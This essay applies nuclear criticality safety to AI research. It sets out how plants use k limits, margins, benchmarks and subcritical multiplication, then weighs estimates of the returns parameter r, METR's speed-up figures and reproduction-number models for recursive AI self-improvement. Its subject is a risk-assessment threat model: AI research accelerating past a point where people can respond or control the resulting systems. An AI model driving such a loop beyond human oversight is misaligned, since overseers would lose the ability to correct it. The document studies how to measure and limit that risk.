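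Nuclear analysts can defend a margin of a few percent because they have compared thousands of calculations with measurements and seen errors of a few percent. AI forecasters have no comparable record of errors. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely between analyses, and nobody has a set of measured feedback loops to show which analysis is most accurate.

### Where 0.95 comes from

An added margin of 0.05 below a k of 1 gives the familiar limit of 0.95. This limit has the force of law for fuel storage at US nuclear power plants under *Criticality accident requirements*, a 1998 rule that is still in the July 2026 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. A plant owner who meets the rule's conditions doesn't have to maintain the criticality alarm system that would otherwise be required.

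Spent fuel often sits in pools of water that contain boron, which absorbs neutrons. The highest permitted k depends on the kind of fuel and on whether the owner relies on the boron.

| Fuel in storage racks | Assumed flooding | Highest permitted k |
|---|---|---|
| New fuel | Water without boron | 0.95 |
| New fuel | Thin, hydrogen-rich fluid at its most reactive density | 0.98 |
| Spent fuel, without relying on boron | Water without boron | 0.95 |
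| Spent fuel, relying on boron | Water with boron | 0.95 |
| The same spent fuel if the boron is missing | Water without boron | below 1 |

Each figure must hold at a 95 percent probability and a 95 percent confidence level, so the owner has to correct the calculated k for bias and uncertainty before comparing it with the limit. In the worked example, a tank exactly at the limit has a calculated k of 0.935. Adding 0.005 for the bias and 0.010 for its uncertainty gives 0.950. A limit of 0.935 on the program's raw result is therefore equivalent to a limit of 0.95 on the corrected result.

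The rule covers a narrow and well-studied case. New fuel may contain at most 5 percent uranium-235, and a finished fuel assembly has a fixed shape and composition that a plant checks closely. For spent fuel in separate storage installations, the NRC's *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* (1988) sets no number and instead requires margins proportional to the uncertainties in the data and methods. Process plants, where material changes from powder to solution to metal, must justify their own margin to the NRC. Canada is stricter here and requires a margin of at least 0.05 wherever a plant relies on calculated values of k. An AI regulator who copied the figure 0.95 would lack the error estimates that make it meaningful.

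### When benchmarks are scarce

Several new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. The physics is familiar, but experimenters have measured few systems like the ones companies now want to build. The international collection has more than 5,000 benchmarks, according to the US Nuclear Criticality Safety Program's project slides (NCSP, 2024). About 430 use HALEU, and only about 19 appear relevant to reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. Experimenters carried out 11 of those before 1980.

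The shortage costs money because plants have to compensate with smaller loads. NCSP gives the example of drums of fuel pebbles, graphite balls containing coated grains of uranium. Shippers can put about 350 pebbles in a drum, which gives a k of only 0.6 in the accident they must assume. A reactor with 400 megawatts of heat output would need about 700 fresh pebbles, or two drums, every day.

A new experiment takes 24 to 54 months and costs $425,000 to $2.1 million, according to notes from a 2021 NRC meeting. The United States has only one general-purpose site for these experiments, in Nevada, according to World Nuclear News' *LANL researchers complete HALEU criticality experiment*. Los Alamos researchers used it for Deimos, a small HALEU assembly.

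The Department of Energy and the NRC are now paying to fill the gaps. Their first call drew 30 proposals worth $28 million, of which they funded $17 million (NCSP, 2025). Nine of the funded projects turn old experiments into benchmarks, five are new experiments with existing fuel, and two need new fuel. In one of the old experiments, from 1973, Oak Ridge researchers arranged cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, in arrays with and without plastic or concrete reflectors, but nobody had evaluated the results as benchmarks (Department of Energy, 2024). Another project, THETA, examines water leaking into containers of fuel pebbles. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Los Alamos researchers test TRISO transportation*, THETA's designers don't expect experiments with other kinds of fuel to reveal the bias for this case.

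In August 2025 the project held a second workshop, this time on gaps that affect plants. *Participation in and Assessment of the Second DNCSH Public Workshop* describes missing experiments as an obstacle to licensing. The Department of Energy's *Call #2 for Experiments and Analysis Work Packages* followed in October, and its topics included uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. In 2026 the NRC still presented the project as a way to fill gaps in criticality data.

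The NRC's 2025 manual describes several options for analysts until the results arrive. They can leave an untested neutron absorber out of the model and accept the higher k. They can also test how much an error in the data would matter. For a panel full of boron, the data are uncertain by at most 2 percent, so an analyst might change the amount of boron by 10 percent and subtract the resulting change in k from the limit. The manual describes this factor of five as arbitrary, chosen because it is easy to defend. As a last resort, the plant and its regulator can agree on an extra margin large enough to cover any effect of the untested material.

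Adding two or three relevant experiments to a large set of irrelevant ones generally isn't enough to validate a program, because the average hides the program's errors on the relevant ones. The CNSC holds that a bias can't be established without experimental data, and it calls validation against another calculation unacceptable. By this standard, agreement between two mathematical models of AI feedback would be little evidence that either is accurate, since nobody has tested either against a feedback loop whose strength is known.

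### Limits that staff can follow

Plant staff have no instrument that shows k, so they follow limits on controlled parameters, which are quantities they can weigh, measure or build into the equipment. The next table gives some of the limits that the CNSC takes from the American standard. Meeting any one of them keeps the material subcritical, as long as a solution stays uniform and the surroundings reflect no more neutrons than a thick layer of water would.

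| Controlled parameter | Uranium-235 in fluoride solution | Plutonium-239 in nitrate solution | Uranium-235 metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.76 kg | 0.48 kg | 20.1 kg |
| Diameter of a cylinder | 13.7 cm | 15.4 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Thickness of a slab | 4.4 cm | 5.5 cm | 1.3 cm |
| Volume | 5.5 liters | 7.3 liters | no separate limit |
| Concentration | 11.6 g per liter | 7.3 g per liter | no separate limit |

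The uranium solution stays subcritical at any concentration and height in a pipe narrower than 13.7 centimeters, because too many neutrons escape through the sides. A very dilute solution stays subcritical in a tank of any size, because the water absorbs too many neutrons. Plants set their working limits below these values to allow for measurement errors and accidental overloading.

The mass limit for metal is about 26 times the limit for solution because hydrogen and other light elements in the solution slow neutrons, an effect called moderation. Uranium dioxide powder has an even higher limit, 32.3 kilograms of uranium-235. That limit applies only while water makes up no more than 1.5 percent of the powder's weight, so a plant that relies on it has to control water as carefully as uranium.

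Where practical, the CNSC wants plants to rely on equipment dimensions, such as the width of a narrow pipe, before procedures, which can fail if a worker misreads a scale. Plants can also use neutron absorbers such as boron and cadmium, preferably built into the equipment as solids, because staff must keep checking that a dissolved absorber is still there. Limiting two parameters at once allows a larger value of each. Under the double-contingency principle, designers combine these controls so that no single failure can cause an accident.

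All these limits depend on experiments that showed how k changes with mass, shape or water content. According to *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Thomas, 1978), the 1956 first edition was based firmly on experimental evidence and was intentionally conservative. By 1978, calculations validated against experiments could extend the data and sometimes replace them.

In 1947 Los Alamos researchers built arrays of weapon parts inside concrete vaults to find out how closely the parts could be stored. They derived a general rule that treated an array like a single object of lower density. Paxton says the rule later proved faulty, although it had erred on the safe side. AI developers have no comparable experiments on the parameters they might control, such as computing power.

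### Subcritical multiplication

Experimenters can also learn how close an assembly is to critical by counting neutrons while k is still below 1. They place a steady neutron source inside it, often a small capsule of radioactive material. One source neutron and all its descendants add up to:

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

M is the subcritical multiplication, the number of times the assembly multiplies the neutrons from its source.

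| k | M | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

As k rises about 4 percent, from 0.95 to 0.99, the neutron count grows fivefold. It is hard to judge by eye where a graph of M will become infinite, so experimenters plot 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero at the critical point. While the assembly is still safely subcritical, they can extend the line to zero and read off the amount of fuel at which it would go critical.

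Suppose a detector records 100 neutrons per minute from the source alone, and the team then adds fuel in steps. Dividing 100 by each new count estimates 1/M. A straight line through the two latest points gives the predicted critical load.

| Fuel loaded | Counts per minute | 1/M | Predicted critical load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 100 | 1.00 | |
| 2 kg | 118 | 0.85 | 13.3 kg |
| 4 kg | 154 | 0.65 | 10.5 kg |
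| 6 kg | 250 | 0.40 | 9.2 kg |
| 7 kg | 400 | 0.25 | 8.7 kg |

The first prediction is far too high because each kilogram adds more to k than the one before. A team that trusted it and loaded 10 kilograms at once would have passed the critical point. Experimenters commonly add no more than half the mass remaining to the latest predicted critical mass, then redraw the line. After the first 2 kilograms, this rule would allow about 5.7 more, for a total of 7.7, which is still below the final estimate.

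The method needs a source of known and steady strength. If the source grew stronger during the experiment, the count would rise even with k unchanged. The method also needs a detector whose count tracks the neutrons in the assembly. A detector too close to the source mostly records neutrons that have never passed through the fuel, and its 1/M plot can fail to show the approach to criticality until late.

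The team must take small, reversible steps and wait for the count to level off after each one. The wait grows as k approaches 1. At k = 0.5, the count comes within 1 percent of its final level after 7 generations, but at 0.99 it takes about 460. Los Alamos teams originally added material by hand. According to Paxton, they switched to remote control after the second fatal accident, which killed Slotin.

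In AI research, the closest counterpart to the neutron source is the work of human researchers. A developer could try to hold that work steady while giving AI systems a larger share of the research. It would have to use the pace of progress in place of the detector's count, although new hardware and ideas from other companies also affect that pace. Reversing a step would be harder than removing fuel, because a developer that takes its AI agents off research will still have the methods they discovered.

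## What could serve as a multiplication factor for AI research

Economists and AI evaluators have used real data to estimate two quantities that might stand in for k in AI research, though neither measures the same thing as k. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The speed-up factor is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it.

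### Deriving r from a growth model

Most work on r starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the form that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 0.8, doubling the team speeds up progress by 74 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the percentage growth a fixed team can achieve halves each time A doubles.

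Suppose AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labor, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. The returns parameter is the ratio r = λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

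Researchers can estimate r from years when people did nearly all the work. If labor and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the equation holds only when β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of labor. Efficiency then doubles r times for every doubling of labor. The same figure applies to cumulative effort, because the running total of a steadily growing effort doubles as often as the effort itself.

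Because r describes research after full automation, it is more like a property of a material than the k of a particular vessel. Just as no amount of natural uranium goes critical in ordinary water, AI research with r below 1 couldn't keep accelerating through software alone, even if AI systems did all of it. If r is above 1, a fully automated loop could accelerate, but today's loop still depends on people and might be well below the threshold.

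### What the data say about r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace in about a year and a half. This forecast assumes full automation from the first day, a constant r and enough computing power for every experiment.

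The λ value of 1.40 is a reason for caution, because λ should be no higher than 1 if researchers get in one another's way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses 1 as its upper limit. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 164 percent. One possible explanation is that some of the gains attributed to researchers came from more computing power. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias because computing power and software improved together over the years the estimates cover. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would probably be lower than the historical estimates.

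Other errors could push the estimate up or down. Ho and Whitfill count researchers as the distinct people who published in a subfield, which misses contributions from neighboring fields. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large general body of data. Including gains from later training and better tools could raise r. The estimates also track the compute needed to train a model, whereas L = C × A depends on the compute needed to run one. Economists have tested the equation on industries that grow by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI software.

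*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure of effort that includes computing power as well as people. It divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of all research inputs. Both seem to triple every year, so the ratio is about 1. But the published estimates it lists for efficiency growth in leading models range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for all stages. If inputs triple, these estimates give a ratio between 0.8 and 2.1. The growth of inputs is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

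### Whether computing power holds r down

Experiments require chips as well as labor, so if a company gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labor can replace computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses 1 percent of the computing power of the largest run, and a company has enough chips for 100 such tests. If the company doubles its software efficiency, the same test needs half as many chips. But the largest run is now effectively twice as large, so an informative test must be twice as large too, and the company can still run only 100. If tests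 could stay the same size, it could run 200.

There is some evidence for each case. Small tests can miss methods that help mainly at large scale, as the transformer does. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI systems might learn to do this better. Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. This shows how heavily companies use experiments, but not how many of those experiments they need.

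A company could settle much of the dispute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers helped little on its own but a great deal when computing power also increased, computing power would be a bottleneck.

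Bottlenecks can also form within the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold efficiency gain in that process reduces the total from 100 units to 55. A thousandfold gain reduces it to just over 50, so overall efficiency never quite doubles. The growth spurt therefore ends while the improved process is still getting better. A measurement during the spurt could put the loop above its threshold shortly before the loop fell back below it.

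Computing power need not stay fixed, however, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Earlier work by Eth and Davidson covered only software. In 2026, Davidson and colleagues modeled hardware research as well and found that automating both fast enough could in principle lead to explosive growth, even if some tasks resist automation. A limit that covered only software feedback would miss feedback through hardware, although chip production takes much longer to change than code.

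### The strength of today's loop

To estimate the loop as it is now, with people still in it, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three links:

loop strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of software efficiency on capability

If the multiplication factor were above 1, AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. If AI supplied all the labor and doubling efficiency doubled that labor, the effects on capability and research would multiply to 1, so the factor would equal r, the return to research.

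Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, the effect of software efficiency on capability is about 6.5. The loop therefore reaches its threshold if each point on the index raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6.

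This is the nearest thing to a published value of k for AI research, and small changes in the data move it across the threshold. If software efficiency grew tenfold instead of threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the loop strength about 1.2.

Another way to measure AI's effect on research gives a much lower result. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on AI labor should reflect how much that labor adds to research. There are no public data on this share. If it were a tenth, the loop strength would be only 0.1 to 0.2, based on older estimates of how far a better AI can replace extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, though they think the loop has been getting stronger. They ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and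 AI labor, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### Estimates of the speed-up

METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured the pace of progress directly by comparing scores since October 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index with the trend from March 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

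The evaluators got a lower figure, 1.4, when they included other companies' models, and they offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

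Small differences in these numbers already matter. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher value as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

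By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help might be keeping progress at its old pace, and a comparison with the past would show no speed-up.

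A new method can also accelerate progress. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that three of four capability measures had sped up relative to the trend since 2023. The best explanation for all three was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR tried to separate such causes when it tentatively put AI's share at 80 percent.

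People also use "speed-up" for quantities that differ widely. The next table shows several from 2026.

| What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day at Anthropic, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff, by their own reports | about 4 times |
| Productivity of technical workers, by their own reports to METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pace of capability gains at Anthropic | about 1.9 times |

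METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The argument relies on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the argument.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. In METR's early-2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced software developers 19 percent slower. By February, METR (2026) thought AI tools were likely speeding developers up more than they had a year earlier, but a lower pay rate had changed who took part. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure.

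### A toy conversion from speed-up to k

The formula for subcritical multiplication, M = 1/(1 − k), suggests a simple way to convert a research speed-up into a value of k. In this analogy, human research is a steady outside source of neutrons, and AI's contribution is their descendants. A speed-up of M then gives k = 1 − 1/M. The following figures are a toy calculation, not a measurement.

| Speed-up | Implied k |
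|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.4 | 0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.9 |

On this reading, a twofold speed-up would give Anthropic a k of 0.5, halfway to a self-sustaining loop. But METR judges that AI causes only about 80 percent of the acceleration. Of the 2 units of progress that Anthropic now makes in the time it once took to make 1, AI would then account for 0.8 and everything else for 1.2. That makes the speed-up from AI 2/1.2, or about 1.67, and lowers k to 0.4.

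The conversion needs several assumptions that nobody has established. It requires the human source to be steady, but the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. It requires a baseline without AI help, but engineers were already using AI during the period METR used for comparison. It also requires units of progress to be interchangeable, as neutrons are, and each unit to produce the same average amount of further progress.

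The assumption that the loop has settled is especially doubtful. The formula adds up every generation of descendants, and at k = 0.9 the sum takes about 43 generations to come within 1 percent of its final value. AI has been doing much of the research at Anthropic for only a few model generations. If the feedback has gone around only once, the speed-up is just 1 + k, so METR's estimate of 1.9 would imply k = 0.9 instead of 0.47, and a twofold speed-up would imply k = 1.

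AI can speed up research without any feedback. If a new AI tool doubles every researcher's output but the resulting research does nothing to improve the next tool, progress runs twice as fast and the multiplication factor k is zero.

The formula also can't show whether k has crossed 1, because every finite speed-up gives a k below 1. Nuclear experimenters avoid this problem by plotting 1/M step by step with a constant source. AI developers would need a series of speed-up measurements under similarly constant conditions, and no company has published one.

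### What each threshold separates

Even if r could be measured perfectly, it would differ from k in a more basic way. A chain reaction with k below 1 and no outside neutron source dies out, whereas fully automated AI research with r below 1 keeps advancing, but at a falling percentage rate. The next table applies the growth model with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

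| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10.3 months | 29.2 months | 136 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months | 17 months |

AI research can keep advancing when r is below 1, whereas a chain reaction dies out when k is below 1. A vessel with k = 0.7 loses 97 percent of its neutrons in ten generations, but AI research with r = 0.7 improves its software a thousandfold in a little over 11 years, with no people involved. At k = 1 the number of neutrons stays constant, while at r = 1 the software improves exponentially. An AI developer could therefore keep r below 1 forever and still build systems that nobody knows how to control.

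The starting pace of research also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of its growth. Society would then face a decade's worth of human-only progress every year, which a limit on r alone would permit.

The comparison works better for an extra gain than for total progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small improvement on top of whatever progress was already under way. Does it lead to a larger improvement in the next cycle or a smaller one? The answer depends on a "recursive reproduction number":

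R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. With a = 1.5, χ = 0.6 and σ = 1, R is 0.9 and the extra gain fades. If the developer improves its testing enough to raise χ to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the gain grows, even if the AI itself hasn't changed.

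In the growth model above, R equals r because the research gain is λ and the growing difficulty is β. So r = 1 separates decay from growth when the quantity is the percentage lead from a one-time improvement. Suppose a lucky discovery makes the software 1 percent more efficient at the start of the table's ten doublings. By the time the software would have become 1,000 times as efficient without the discovery, the lead has shrunk to about 0.1 percent at r = 0.7, stayed at 1 percent at r = 1, or grown to about 18 percent at r = 1.4.

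Burtsev concludes that the speed of progress doesn't show whether R exceeds 1. More staff or chips can speed up development without changing R, much as a stronger neutron source raises the neutron count in a subcritical assembly. When R is just above 1, the extra growth is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary acceleration. To tell the difference, a developer would have to measure the gain and the growing difficulty over several generations of AI.

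The measurement may have to cover more than one company. If two companies each have R = 0.7 internally, a regulator who checked them separately would approve both, because each is below the threshold. But if each also receives 0.4 from improvements at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the pair has R = 1.1 and is above the threshold, like the two vessels described earlier that are subcritical apart but critical together.

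### The choice of scale and the limits of measurement

AI researchers have no agreed unit of capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the philosopher Toby Ord published through the research organization Forethought in August 2026, shows that the choice of unit can change the apparent law of growth. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year. It is correct to describe its progress as linear in Elo or as exponential in odds.

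The same problem affects the exponent in the growth model. If A grows at a rate proportional to its size, the exponent is 1 and the loop is exactly at the threshold. The logarithm of A then grows at a constant rate, so an analyst who used it to measure capability would find an exponent of 0, well below the threshold. Avoiding this ambiguity requires a measure with a natural unit, such as the computing power needed for a fixed task. However, such a measure describes efficiency and gives less information about whether an AI can do anything new.

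Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between an AI's failures grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100 percent. Ord suggests that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon could do every kind of task in the test and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

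Ord's strictest definition of an explosion is growth that would reach infinity in a finite time if the equation held forever. Whether this happens depends on how the rate of improvement changes with capability at every level, including levels that no AI has reached. If capability A improves at a rate of A × log(A), the exponent measured at A = 1,000 is about 1.14. An analyst who assumed that the exponent would stay there would predict infinite capability by a definite date, but the true curve never becomes infinite, although it grows faster than any exponential. Similarly, monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20 percent, then 30 percent looks like the start of an explosion but fits a curve that stays finite at every date. Measurements over a finite range therefore can't confirm or exclude an explosion unless the analyst makes strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. An explosion also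 depends on how long each generation takes.

This result is less damaging to a safety limit than it may seem. A regulator needs to know whether the next few doublings of capability will come faster than people can respond, not whether capability would reach infinity, which nobody expects of a real system. Measurements near the current level are relevant to that. Fermi could likewise use his measurements to predict the effect of withdrawing the control rod another foot, though not how an unlimited chain reaction would end. The larger problem for AI is that the measurements are noisy and the outcome is very sensitive to small differences near the threshold.

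### What rough estimates can still support

Ord accepts that a measured exponent above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion and that one below 1 is limited evidence against it. Changes in the exponent over time may be more informative than any single value, because a biased method can still show a trend if the bias stays about the same.

Most of the available trends suggest that AI's speed-up of research is growing. Cunningham and colleagues find that self-reported gains from AI have risen, though their size is hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent unreleased models raised an estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The METR evaluators had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the evidence seems to have persuaded people who did not begin with that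 conclusion. Google DeepMind's October report is the main counterexample. All three central estimates of r are above 1, so diminishing returns may not keep automated research from accelerating.

This is enough to justify caution, but setting a numerical margin like those in nuclear plants would require much smaller errors. The narrowest of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals extends about 0.7 on either side of its midpoint. Subtracting that uncertainty from 1, as nuclear analysts do with the uncertainty in a calculated k, would limit the highest acceptable estimate of r to about 0.3, before any added margin for unknown errors. For the other two intervals, the limit would be below zero.

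## Why the time per generation matters as much as the multiplication factor

An error in k does less harm when growth is slow enough for people to notice it and respond. For k slightly above 1, the time a chain reaction takes to double is roughly

doubling time = 0.69 × T / (k − 1)

where T is the generation time. Halving T speeds up growth as much as doubling the amount by which k exceeds 1. Estimates for AI research are too rough to show which side of the threshold the loop is on, but the length of a generation is something a developer can record with a calendar.

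### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

When uranium-235 splits, about 99.35 percent of the new neutrons, called prompt neutrons, are released at once. The other 0.65 percent, called delayed neutrons, come from the radioactive fragments an average of about 13 seconds later.

Suppose k is 1.0006, as in Chicago Pile-1, and a prompt neutron takes a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. If every neutron were prompt, the reaction would double after 1,155 generations, or about 1.2 seconds. The 14 doublings that took Fermi's team 28 minutes would have taken 16 seconds. Delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to

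0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 = about 0.086 seconds

and the doubling time to about a minute and a half. A fuller calculation, which separates the delayed neutrons by how late they are, gives a little over a minute. Analysts reached a similar figure for a 1997 accident at a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia. In the second of its six bursts, k was about 1.0006 and the power doubled every 77 seconds, according to McLaughlin and colleagues.

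The reaction grows this slowly only while it depends on delayed neutrons. At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994. Each burst of prompt fissions therefore fades, and the reaction continues only as delayed neutrons start new ones. The prompt factor reaches 1 when k is about 1.0065. The reaction is then prompt critical, meaning it can grow without delayed neutrons. At k = 1.02, the reaction in Chicago Pile-1 would have doubled about 19 times a second.

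Physicists measure the range from critical to prompt critical in dollars and cents. The full range is one dollar, so k = 1.0006 is about 9 cents above critical.

### Is prompt criticality a cliff?

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* puts the margin between a useful reactor and an exploding one at slightly more than half a percent. To test this, the next table applies the standard equations for delayed neutrons to three prompt generation times. The calculation leaves out any effect of the reaction's own heat.

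| k | Graphite pile (1 millisecond) | Uranium solution (0.1 millisecond) | Bare uranium metal (0.00001 millisecond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 77 seconds | 76 seconds | 76 seconds |
| 1.005 | 1.4 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 0.6 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1.008 | 0.3 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 5 millionths of a second |

As the multiplication factor rises from 1.005 to 1.008, the doubling time in the graphite pile shortens steadily, with no abrupt change at 1.0065. In bare metal, the same increase makes growth more than 100,000 times faster. How steep the change is depends on the gap between the fast and slow generation times.

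In solutions, heat makes the change even gentler. Barbry and Fouillaud's *Criticality Accident Studies and Research Performed in the Valduc Criticality Laboratory, France* describes about 70 experiments between 1967 and 1972 that reproduced accidents in uranium solution at an installation called CRAC. A reactor called SILENE has made more than 2,000 such runs since 1974. McLaughlin and colleagues see no significant difference in power history between excursions that peak at 90 cents and at 110 cents. Both start with a spike, continue with weaker spikes every 10 to 20 seconds and eventually level off. The first spike disappears only at about 50 cents or less.

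The reaction limits itself because its energy warms the solution and breaks some of the water into gas bubbles. The solution expands, more neutrons escape and k falls below 1, a process called quenching. The first spike usually produces about 10¹⁵ fissions per liter, enough to warm a liter of water by about 7 degrees Celsius. The bubbles then rise to the surface, k goes back up and the power rises again.

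In the simplest model of quenching, k falls in proportion to the energy released so far. A sudden jump above prompt critical then produces a burst with a total energy of

E = 2 × Δk / b

where Δk is how far k starts above prompt critical and b is how much k falls per unit of energy. By the end of the burst, k is as far below prompt critical as it was above it at the start. The generation time doesn't appear in the formula. A shorter one makes the burst briefer and more intense, but the total energy is the same as long as the quenching keeps up.

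In metal, thermal expansion soon fails to keep up with the rising power. Los Alamos deliberately produced bursts in the Godiva assemblies, which were made of nearly solid enriched uranium. At 4 or 5 cents above prompt critical, expansion began to lag, and the energy released started to grow more steeply than the formula predicts. At 10 or 11 cents, about 0.07 percent in k above prompt critical, shock waves started to damage the assembly.

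A 1962 test at the Spert reactor in Idaho failed in a different way, because the team had modeled the growth of the chain reaction correctly but did not predict the damage. Earlier runs, in which the power grew 2.7-fold every 5.0 or 4.6 milliseconds, had bent some fuel plates and melted a little fuel, and the team saw no sign that a slightly faster run would behave differently. When the power grew 2.7-fold every 3.2 milliseconds, the chain reaction behaved almost exactly as predicted and shut itself down. About 15 milliseconds later, heat from the molten fuel turned water to steam so quickly that the explosion destroyed the core.

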